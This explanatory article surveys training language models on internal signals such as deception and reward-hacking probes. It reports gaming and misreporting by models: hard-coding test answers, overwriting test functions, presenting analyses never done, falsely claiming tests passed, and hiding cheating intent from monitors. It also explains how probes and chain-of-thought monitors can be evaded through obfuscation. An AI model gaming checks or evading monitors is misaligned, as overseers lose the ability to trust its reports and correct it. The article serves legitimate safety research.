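# Training AI models on internal safety signals: methods, risks and counterfactual tests in the training loop

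## What it means to train on a model's internal signals

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches a neural network to predict text. Post-training then pushes the network towards the behaviour its developer wants, mostly by having people or programs score its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. When researchers train on internal signals, they also compute a score from the numbers inside the network as it works, such as an estimate of whether it is lying, and let that score influence what the network learns.

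In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind, argues that training on a model's internals is worth researching. He argues that some things a developer cares about, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons, may be much easier to specify using the model's internals than its text output. Other researchers object that after such training, the tools auditors need to check the finished model could become unreliable.

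### A coding model that can pass without solving

Suppose a developer is training a model to write small programs, and one task asks for a function that returns the n-th prime number. Three tests, which the model can see, check that the inputs 1, 5 and 10 give 2, 11 and 29. The model can write a routine that searches for primes, or it can write three lines that return the correct answers for those three inputs and nothing useful for any other. Anthropic (2025) calls the second approach hard-coding in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a release). Both programs pass every test, so a developer who rewards passing tests rewards both equally.

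Hard-coding is one form of reward hacking, which is earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found exploits of this general kind in all the frontier models it covered, and that training models to reason with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) substantially raised the rate. Qi, Wright and colleagues write in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is very hard to get rid of when developers use a lot of reinforcement learning.

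*Steering RL Training*, a small experiment from December 2025, shows a model learning to reward hack. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems, but left a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. The model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training, and hacked 79% of the time afterward. In another 14% of cases, it wrote a correct program but still replaced the test function. A grader that checks only whether the program works would find nothing wrong in those cases.

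A good output is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same problem outside coding. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found cases in which the model privately guessed an answer, then presented the user with an analysis it had not done. A grader that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a real derivation.

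Developers don't always need to look at a model's internals. Internal signals are most useful when cheating is hard to detect from the text. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* trained a very small model on arithmetic with a planted loophole, and could detect the hack almost perfectly from the model's internals. But the hack consisted of copying a number from the prompt, so anyone who read the answer could see it too. The three-line prime function is just as easy to spot. Cheating is harder to spot in larger pieces of software. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), language models that reviewed transcripts for cheating caught 86–89% of cases on short algorithmic puzzles, but only 42–65% on repairs that spanned several files.

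### How a reward changes the model

Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it π. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response y. A rollout is one complete response or sequence of actions that the policy produces. The reward is the number a grader assigns to a rollout, here 1 if the program passes all three tests and 0 if it does not.

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to lower. The gradient measures, for each of the network's adjustable weights, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeats many small steps, each of which moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

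A common recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them. Each rollout gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

In simplified form, the loss is the negative sum of A · log π(y | x) over the group. Lowering it makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For example, if four attempts at the prime task are a real solution, a hard-coded one and two programs that fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The step therefore reinforces the hard-coded program as strongly as the real solution. If hard-coding is easier for the model to produce, it will appear more often in later groups and be reinforced more.

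Many recipes also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(y, x) = R(y, x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π₀ the reference model, and β the price of each unit of drift. If the reference model almost never hard-codes, a high β makes the habit expensive to acquire. It makes every other change expensive as well, including the ones the developer wants.

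### Reading the inside of the network

As the coding model reads the task and writes its program, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one). Each list is a vector h, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where related content often lies along a common direction.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for such a direction for shortcuts. They wrote pairs of sentences from ordinary life that differed only in whether someone took an easy but illegitimate way out, recorded the activations for each sentence, and averaged the differences within pairs to get a direction d. The product h · d measures how far the activations for any new text point in that direction. They used no programming examples to build d, yet it separated hacking from non-hacking rollouts in their coding experiment with an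 AUC of 97, where 50 is chance. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest rollout. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of 51 to 57.

A probe does a similar job using labelled examples. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations that a standard function converts into a probability. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a logistic regression on the activations in the network's middle layer at the last token of a response. For the running example, a developer would collect programs known to hard-code and programs known not to, record the activations behind each, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. The score from a probe or a direction is the internal signal.

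The probe's score is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Passing tests was a reasonable sign of a working program until training began to reward it, and reward hacking followed. Similarly, if training rewards a low probe score, the model may stop hard-coding, or it may keep hard-coding but change its activations or coding style so that the score stays low. Researchers call the second outcome obfuscation.

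### Four places where the signal can enter training

A signal can enter training through the labels. In preference learning, someone marks the better response in each pair, and training favours responses like the ones marked better. Cundy and Gleave studied a scheme in which a lie detector's only role is to flag suspicious responses and send them to a more careful and more expensive reviewer. In the coding case, a reviewer in a hurry might prefer the tidy three-line program, and a flag from the probe would prompt a closer look. The scheme does not remove the incentive to deceive. Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so the highest-scoring behaviour was still to lie without setting off the detector.

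The signal can also go straight into the reward. *Steering RL Training* subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program whenever a probe flagged a rollout as a hack. With the four rollouts above, and a probe that flags only the hard-coded program, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are about +1.7 for the real solution and −0.6 for each of the others, so the hard-coded program gets the same advantage as one that fails. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probe scores as the reward itself to train a model to correct or retract its own false claims. Its probes read a frozen earlier copy of the model as it processes the policy's text, so changes in the policy's own activations do not alter the reading.

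A more direct route is to add the score to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · probe score

Here λ sets how much the score counts. The gradient now passes through the probe into the activations and, unlike a reward, shows how each weight affects the probe's reading.

The remaining method changes the activations during training and leaves the scoring alone. Wu and Tang tested a version of it to compare with their reward penalty. As the model generated its training rollouts, they subtracted any positive component of its activations along the shortcut direction. For an activation vector h and a direction d of length 1, h becomes h − max(h · d, 0) · d. The coding model would write its attempts at the prime task with part of its shortcut representation missing, and training would update the weights based on those attempts. Developers can also add a direction, which is called steering.

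Monitoring differs from all four because the readings are never used to update the weights. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a system that reads activations token by token and estimates the probability that a response is a reward hack. A person or another program can then block the response or investigate it. Anthropic used internal readings in this way when it audited Claude Opus 5.

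Monitoring with a signal and training on it can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Steering RL Training* also tried screening, which drops flagged rollouts before the update. Screening counts as training, though it resembles monitoring, because it determines what the model learns from. A company that discards every model its monitor flags and retrains until one passes is also selecting on the signal, though far more weakly than a procedure that uses it at every step.

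### What a counterfactual test adds

A probe reading shows a correlation. Suppose a probe scores high on most hard-coded programs and low on most real solutions. It may be detecting something that causes hard-coding, but it may equally be detecting task difficulty, since difficult tasks produce different activations and also make shortcuts more likely. In that case, penalising the score would penalise honest attempts at difficult tasks as well as cheating.

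A counterfactual test changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and measures the change in behaviour. The term covers a family of experiments rather than one established method. For the prime task, a researcher would sample many rollouts with the three tests in the prompt and count how many hard-code the expected answers, then remove the tests, sample again and repeat the count. If the model was copying the answers from the tests, it can no longer do so.

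Zhong and colleagues ran this comparison on realistic software repairs. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. One therefore has to count honest solutions as well as hard-coded programs, or a model that had only become worse at passing tests would appear to have stopped cheating. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and prevented tampering, though models could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected output.

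Zhong and colleagues' benchmark alters tests so that they contradict the written specification. If the second test were changed to expect 12 as the fifth prime, a program that searches for primes would still return 11 and fail, while a program that copies the expected value would pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks altered in this way, despite instructions to put the specification first. It passed 2.9% of the altered algorithmic puzzles.

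The same test can be run inside the network by removing the feature, leaving the prompt unchanged, and checking whether the hard-coding stops. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built a direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday tasks that involved no hacking. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the score on this direction tended to rise in the turns before a hack. But 73% of the runs that never cheated also reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would have raised many false alarms. Intervening on the direction was more informative. On an impossible coding task, subtracting a moderate amount of it cut cheating from 97% to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer.

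Doubling the dose reduced cheating to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. The cheating stopped because the model no longer registered the failures.

Researchers can also change one part of the training. *Steering RL Training* trained the same small model on the same problems without the loophole, and the model hacked about 0% of the time, compared with 79% when the loophole was present. This shows that the loophole caused the hacking, rather than reinforcement learning in general. To measure what an internal signal contributes, researchers need a control run that is identical except that the signal doesn't affect training. Otherwise, a fall in hard-coding might be what ordinary training would have produced.

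## Deciding whether to train on an internal signal

A control run can show what an internal signal contributed, but only after training ends. By then the model may have learned to keep its score on the signal low without behaving any better. Developers therefore have to decide in advance whether to train on a signal or save it for checking the finished model. Many AI safety researchers think developers should always save it, and call training on it "the most forbidden technique".

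### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

The coding model that can pass its three tests by hard-coding the answers shows how this happens. Suppose it makes 100 attempts. Ten are real solutions, 60 are hard-coded programs that a probe flags, one is a hard-coded program that the probe misses, and 29 fail the tests. A program earns 1 for passing and loses 1 if the probe flags it. The ten real solutions and the missed hack then have a reward of 1, and everything else has 0. The GRPO formula gives each of those eleven attempts the same advantage, about +2.8, because the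 reward depends only on the tests and the probe, and the missed hack passes both.

With these numbers the penalty probably helps, because ten attempts push the model towards solving the problem and one pushes it towards undetected cheating. But if the problem is so difficult that none of the 100 attempts is a real solution, the missed hack is the only attempt that gets any reward, and its advantage rises to about +9.9. Training with the same probe and penalty then teaches the model to cheat without detection.

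Even if a detector made no mistakes during training, a model that had learned to write honest programs would earn the same rewards as one that had learned to satisfy the detector. Developers could not tell from the rewards which one they had trained. The two models would behave differently only later, on a task where the detector was wrong.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put more weight on auditing when he made the objection in 2025. He distinguished a model's output, the method that produces it, and the technique a developer uses to analyse that method. He argued that developers should train only on the output, because they need the analysis to detect misbehaviour. If they train on the analysis, it stops working where they most need it. Before training, a low probe score is some evidence that the coding model solved the problem, but training selects for low scores, so afterwards an honest model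 and an obfuscating one would both have them.

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz point to two different problems, and either could occur without the other. A model might really stop hard-coding while its activations shift so much that the old probe no longer works. The developer would then have a better model but be less able to confirm that it is better.

Yudkowsky does not regard training on outputs as safe either. In his list, he also complains that current methods let developers optimise only what they can observe from outside, and that a model with bad aims could behave well to fool them. People who want to train on internals often start from the same complaint.

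### Every training signal is a proxy

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replies that this objection would apply to all training, because all training optimises a proxy for the behaviour a developer wants. Passing three tests, for example, is a proxy for a working program, and models learn to exploit that too. He observes that researchers conventionally accept training on behaviour, disapprove of training on written reasoning, and mostly don't train on internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat the three differently, and thinks the choice depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

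He lists several of those facts. Researchers don't know whether training against a frozen probe would stop them from fitting a new, working probe to the finished model, or whether the damage would spread to other tools, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations). They also don't know how much harder it is for a model to defeat a probe when the gradient doesn't pass through it, or whether any of this would achieve something that existing methods can't.

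Nanda guesses that training on a probe is more likely to work when the model has an acceptable alternative to defeating it, because training tends to find the easiest change that raises the reward. The probe then only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. It has to be extremely robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it. The two groups of 100 attempts above differ in this way.

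He is also wary of repeatedly refitting the probe during training, a practice that other researchers defend. He thinks using internals to make a model write tidier code, or adapt to a user's language and culture, is much less likely to damage auditing than using them to train away deception.

Nanda also questions how much developers have to lose. In February 2026, he wrote that he trusted no existing lie detector and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards was still experimental. That part of his argument has probably weakened, because Anthropic has since used internal readings in its audit of Claude Opus 5. The more developers rely on such readings, the more they lose if training spoils them.

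A deeper disagreement is whether experiments can answer the question at all. Yudkowsky argues that training against bad behaviour in a toy version of a dangerous situation produces local patches that break once a system becomes far more capable. If he is right, finding that a small model remains readable after a probe penalty tells us little about such systems. Nanda's programme requires results to carry over to at least somewhat more capable models. The experiments are plainly relevant to the models that companies are training now, and developers making decisions about those models have little other evidence. Neither side has evidence about much more capable systems that should change the other's mind.

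Nanda also gave a practical reason to worry less about the research. He thought frontier companies would find it so painful to add internals to their training software that they would do it only for a major gain. This inconvenience is weak protection. A commenter on his essay replied that the change would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that putting a probe score in the reward would be only "fairly annoying". A developer can let the model finish its rollouts, then run it over the text again and read the activations.

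Another comment in the same discussion pointed to reward models as a precedent. Developers have used them for years, with no obvious harm to interpretability. A reward model is a language model with a simple linear layer on top that turns the final activations into a score, a structure much like a probe's. But it is normally a separate network that computes the score from its own activations, not the policy's. That makes it a much better precedent for running a probe on a frozen copy than for running one on the model being trained.

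### Keeping one measure untouched

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, accepts Nanda's premise. He wrote in 2026 that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour in the high-stakes situations that matter, and that he sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but never on reasoning. His condition is that developers keep some test of what the model is really thinking, and never train on that test or anything remotely similar. He would prefer several such tests, and considers the model's written reasoning the best candidate.

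Kokotajlo's rule is more permissive than Mowshowitz's. It would let a developer train on a probe and keep the written reasoning for auditing, but it would forbid training on both, which would leave neither for auditing. Some researchers who favour training on internals now take a similar position. They don't rule out any type of signal in advance, but they require the developer to keep other measures whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the training signal.

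Deciding which detectors count as similar is difficult. Two detectors may have the same blind spots, so that a hard-coded program that gets past one also gets past the other. Or they may start with different blind spots but degrade together, because the change that defeats one also defeats the other. Two probes fitted to the same examples at neighbouring layers could easily be similar in both ways, while a probe and a programmer who reads the finished code have much less in common.

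Developers can also measure how similar several detectors are by training a small model against one of them, then counting how much misbehaviour remains and how much of it the others still catch. If the others have become worse at catching it, they were not independent enough of the first to serve as a check.

Training can make a measure less reliable even when the measure is not used in training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on a model's outputs, without scoring its written reasoning, can still make that reasoning less revealing. A developer who holds out a measure therefore still has to test whether it works after training.

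A detector that is good enough to audit a model is often good enough to help train it, so reserving it for audits means giving up a way to improve the model. Some researchers would accept a less independent check in return for training out more bad behaviour. But a developer who does that is less able to tell whether the behaviour went away or became harder to see.

### Who has to show that it is safe

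Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger case for caution in a comment on Nanda's essay. He denied that critics were holding a model's internals to an unusual standard. He argued that activations give rise to written reasoning, which leads to the output, so developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the activations are now obfuscated, and developers have nothing earlier to check.

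Nanda replied that "internals" is a large category. Linear probes might break while nonlinear ones survive. Activation oracles might work where all probes fail, and a probe for one concept might fail while probes for others still work. He also acknowledged that everything might turn out to be very fragile. His reply shows that Schoen's sequence need not end at the activations, but a developer still needs to know whether a particular second tool would survive.

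Schoen also argued that the burden of proof is inverted. He thinks the people who want to train on an internal signal should have to show that doing so is safe, but he expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. He said this happened with written reasoning, which Anthropic at first simply optimised, and OpenAI had to write a paper to make the case that doing so leads to obfuscation. He fears that companies will also train against internal detectors by default if this seems to solve reward hacking and nobody has a separate detector they trust.

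Nanda wrote that even if a company never checked, an outsider could easily run the experiment, and that he would probably assign it to one of his students. He would also require outsiders to show either that the technique does not work and has only broken the evaluation, or that the tool it broke was useful in the first place.

Schoen has the better argument on this point, at least for deployed models. Outside researchers can build a probe and show that obfuscation happens in an open model, but they can't show whether it happened in a particular company's training run, because only the company has the earlier versions of the model, the training data and the probe. Nanda presents his position as a claim about research, where it is easier to defend, because a small experiment that ends in obfuscation harms nobody and answers one of his questions.

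### Can the reward leave the detector's evidence alone?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with most of the objection. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he quotes both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz and says that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. The one exception he allows, which he considers a long shot, is that interpretability might someday become good enough to detect every problematic thought. But he thinks a different design, such as the one in the human brain, could avoid the most obvious failure.

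People feel good or bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering. Byrnes argues from this that something in the brain must read a person's beliefs and turn them into reward, much as a probe in the training loop does. He thinks this works as well as it does because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and uses prediction errors to update beliefs and reward to update desires.

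In his simplified version, a desire is a linear function of beliefs. If the vector b represents a belief or plan, the brain values it at w · b, where w is a set of learned weights. Reward adjusts w, while prediction error adjusts the process that produces b. The detector reads b, and because reward never adjusts b directly, reward doesn't push beliefs into a form the detector can't read.

Byrnes corrected this argument on 13 February 2026. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. Nothing in the design would create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system try it more often. A plan that only partly escapes the probe might also earn slightly more reward than the others, and the system could then improve on it step by step. Byrnes still thinks the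 design is much less obviously doomed than the equivalent in language models, because reward cannot build the evasive plan directly.

The missed hack in the earlier example succeeds this way, although nothing designed it to. It appeared once in 100 attempts, and the reward made it more common.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the human version is robust, either. He thinks people learn to steer their attention away from things that would set off an unpleasant reaction, so their beliefs stay accurate but set off the reaction less often. Similarly, an obfuscating model would still represent the fact that it was cheating, but in a form that the probe didn't detect.

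The larger obstacle is that a language model has no known division between beliefs and desires. An ordinary training step can adjust all the weights, including those that produce the activations the probe reads. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen parts of a network, so that the internal signal would update only the parts responsible for desires. The commenter also warned that such parts may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

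Goodfire's frozen copy achieves some of what Byrnes wants more simply, since training can't change the activations that the probes read. But the copy processes text that the policy wrote, and the policy can still find, by chance, text that misleads the copy. Byrnes's correction applies to this setup as much as to his own.

### What happened with written reasoning

Researchers have much more experience training on a model's written reasoning than on its activations. Many recent models write a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and developers often have a second model check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

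*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) studied what happens when that second model's verdict enters the reward. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks learned to cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests could run. GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor. It caught 95% of the cheating when it saw the reasoning as well as the actions, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone.

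Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning, and compared the result with a run that had no such penalty. A little of this pressure produced a more capable and better-behaved model. Under heavier pressure, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept somewhat worse performance to keep the model's reasoning monitorable.

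This experiment is the best direct evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, since it produced both effects he described. It was also a difficult case for the monitor used in the reward, which read the model's reasoning but not the resulting code. The model could therefore satisfy the monitor by changing its reasoning while still cheating in the code.

Companies have since done something similar by accident. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's account of training runs in which the grading models could see the policy's reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. So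 it seems that graders can sometimes see the reasoning without ruining it for monitoring. This doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, because letting a grader see the reasoning puts much weaker pressure on it than penalising every sign of cheating in it.

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why results differ. It splits the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning. The parts conflict if reasoning that scores well makes a high-scoring output less likely. They are orthogonal if neither affects the other, and aligned if the same reasoning serves both. The models' reasoning became less useful to a monitor only when the two parts conflicted.

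In the coding task, for example, if the easiest way to pass the tests is to hard-code the answers, a penalty for reasoning about hard-coding conflicts with the reward for passing. The model can satisfy both only by hard-coding without mentioning it or by learning to solve the problem. A reward for reasoning in plain English doesn't conflict with the reward for passing, because the model can write its reasoning in plain English equally well whether it hard-codes the answers or solves the problem.

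*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to make their reasoning easier to monitor by increasing the mutual information between their reasoning and their output, which measures how much a reader who knows one learns about the other. The objective concentrates on the responses whose reasoning is least informative. It needs no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model is not trained to satisfy a particular detector. Across three safety benchmarks, the training improved predictions of unsafe behaviour from both the written reasoning and an activation probe. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade monitors.

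#### How far this carries over to activations

*Monitoring Monitorability* compares written reasoning and activations as partial views of what a model is doing. It argues that developers usually need a view that lets them tell particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm, rather than one that is faithful in every respect. The same standard suits a probe. It must still distinguish hard-coded programs from real ones after training, but it doesn't have to capture everything that led the model to hard-code.

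Baker and colleagues' experiment most resembles putting a probe score in the reward. In both cases the detector's output reaches the model only as a number attached to a whole rollout, and rollouts that evade the detector become more common. But the policy chooses every word of its reasoning, so reward acts on the reasoning directly. It doesn't choose its activations that way; they change when the weights change, and reward affects them less directly. Obfuscation of activations should therefore be slower or rarer under a reward penalty, but this is an inference that the experiments on written reasoning can't confirm. Those experiments provide even less evidence about adding a probe score to the loss, where the gradient passes through the probe.

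It's also unclear how reassuring models' limited control over their reasoning is. OpenAI found that frontier models did surprisingly badly when instructed to control their chain of thought, and in open models this ability fell further with more post-training. OpenAI takes this as a hopeful sign that models may be unable to hide their reasoning from monitors. But following an instruction differs from adapting over a long training run, and the model that Baker and colleagues trained did adapt. A model's inability to alter its activations on request therefore doesn't show that training can't alter them.

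Kaufmann and colleagues' distinction probably carries over best to internal signals, because it concerns the rewards rather than what the detector reads. Before collecting any activations, a developer can ask whether earning a low probe score conflicts with earning a high task reward. Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers created such a conflict by valuing an undetected lie above a truthful answer. However, Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions on written reasoning, so someone would still have to repeat the tests with probes.

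Losing a readable chain of thought also differs from losing a working probe. People can read a chain of thought without special tools, and Nanda thinks this is why researchers found it easy to persuade companies that it was worth protecting. Few people would notice if a probe stopped working. But a probe may be easier to replace. Nanda expects that developers who train against a frozen probe could probably fit another one afterwards, whereas even a better monitor of the text will not find a computation that has moved out of the written reasoning altogether.

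### Questions to answer before starting

To find out whether the model can earn the reward honestly, the developer can sample from it before adding any penalty and check, by hand or with hidden tests, how many of the successful attempts are real solutions. The average over all tasks can mislead, because GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt. Even if most tasks are solvable, each impossible one can still give a large advantage to whichever hack the probe misses. Zhong and colleagues altered tasks so that the tests contradicted the specification and no honest program could pass. Training on such tasks with a probe penalty would reward only undetected cheating, so it's better to repair or remove them. If the tasks are sound but too difficult, the developer can teach the model the missing skill first.

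Before training, the developer should name the measures it will hold out and record how well each one works on the starting model, since a later failure is hard to recognise without a baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let reasoning reach their graders, and OpenAI found out because it had built a system to look for such cases. A company that wants to reserve a probe for auditing needs a similar check that no reward, data filter or choice between model versions depends on it. Developers also need held-out measures to decide when to stop training on the signal. Baker and colleagues found that light pressure helped but heavy pressure did harm, and a developer can't tell from the training signal when the pressure has become harmful.

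A held-out measure is more useful the less it resembles the training signal. If the training signal is a probe, a second probe fitted to the same examples is a poor check on it. A probe fitted to different examples, at a different layer and after training has finished, is better, and a behavioural test that uses no activations is better still. Where possible, the developer should first train a small model against the signal and see which of the other measures get worse.

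*What is lost if training breaks the signal?* Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that an internal reading alone is unlikely to persuade enough people to take strong action against a misaligned model, and that they will need to see behaviour they can understand. Internal readings can still help investigators find that behaviour, for example by pointing to an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. So when a probe breaks, the developer mainly loses a way of finding bad behaviour. For hard-coding in short programs the loss is small, because a reviewer can find the same fault by reading the code. But a probe for deception may be the only way to find cases that no reviewer would think to look for, and a developer with no other way to find them has good reason to keep the probe out of training.

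## Choosing a signal and checking what it measures

A probe is useful for training or audits only if it measures what the developer thinks it measures. One meant to detect hard-coding may instead detect a difficult task, a short program or an instruction to cheat. The developer can rule out many of these explanations while building the probe, but needs an intervention to test whether the property it measures also causes the hard-coding.

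### Building a probe

The developer begins by collecting examples with and without the behaviour. For hard-coding, they could sample many attempts at each programming task and use tests the model can't see to sort the hard-coded programs from the real solutions. Taking both kinds from the same tasks stops the probe from separating them by task difficulty. The developer should also keep some tasks entirely for testing. Otherwise, the probe may do well by recognising tasks it has seen. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) took this precaution with the factual statements it used to test lie detectors.

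Real misbehaviour can be rare, so researchers often tell a model to misbehave and record what happens. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) had Google's Gemma 3 models answer 1,000 factual questions under instructions to be honest and again under instructions to give false answers. When told to give false answers, the models still answered correctly in 29–41% of cases. The probe distinguished both these correct answers and the successful lies from the answers given under honest instructions, with an AUC of at least 99.8 for each. So it was detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than whether the model had lied. A hard-coding probe built from instructed cheating could have the same fault, and might miss a model that cheats without being told to.

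Next, the developer chooses which layer and which token to read. Kumar read the last token of each response and fitted a probe at every layer. The best layer was the 8th of 26 in the smallest model and the 33rd of 34 in the next smallest, so there is no reliable rule for choosing the layer. The developer has to compare several layers on validation data, which are examples not used for fitting or final testing.

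The last token is convenient but may be a poor choice when the cheating is in a single line of a long program. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two other options. One probe averaged its score over every token of the model's reply. For the other, the researchers asked the model after its reply whether it had lied, and the probe read the activations at the token where the model answered yes or no.

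The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns an activation vector h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b shifts the total up or down. If w · h + b is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + c‖w‖²

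where y is 1 for a hard-coded program and 0 for a real solution. The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could otherwise memorise them. The developer chooses c by testing several values on examples left out of the fitting.

If half the examples were hacks but only 2% of real rollouts are, the score p will be much higher than the probability that a new rollout is a hack. So instead of treating p as a probability, the developer picks a threshold, flags every rollout that scores above it, and measures what fraction of the flagged rollouts are hacks.

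The threshold also has to be set on data the probe was not fitted to, because the probe separates the examples it was fitted to better than it will separate new ones. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of a model's replies to ordinary requests. They also reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 deception probe and found a discrepancy in the released code that set its threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with the reported 96% or more.

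For a coding model, honest programs written for the training tasks are a better basis for the threshold than ordinary chat. The developer needs a lot of them, because a 1% false positive rate is only one program in 100. Even with 1,000 programs it is about ten, and chance alone could easily make that seven or thirteen.

If the developer suspects that the probe is measuring something else, they can test for it. Kumar tested whether the deception probes were measuring entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about its next word. Removing everything that entropy could explain lowered the AUC by at most 0.4 points, so the probes were measuring something other than entropy. A developer could use the same method to check whether a hard-coding probe is measuring program length or task difficulty.

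### How many of the flags are right

Suppose a developer runs a probe over 10,000 rollouts, of which 2% are hacks. The probe has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 180 of the 200 hacks and 98 of the 9,800 honest rollouts. Of its 278 flags, 65% are right. In general, if a fraction q of the rollouts are hacks, the share of flags that are right is

TPR · q / (TPR · q + FPR · (1 − q))

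where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A detector that is wrong about only 1% of honest work can still be wrong in a third of its accusations, because there is so much more honest work than cheating.

The 98 mistakes take up some of a reviewer's time if the flags go to a reviewer, but they change the model if the flags reduce its reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the same task under GRPO and all eight are real solutions. Without the probe, they have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. If the probe wrongly flags one of them and the penalty cancels its reward, that solution gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4. The model can then learn only to avoid whatever set off the probe.

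A probe tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. Random mistakes would do little harm, since they would mostly cancel out over many steps. If the probe mistakes honest programs that use a lookup table for hard-coded ones, training will discourage lookup tables, even where they are the best solution. The 20 hacks that the probe misses keep their full reward, and they may also have something in common.

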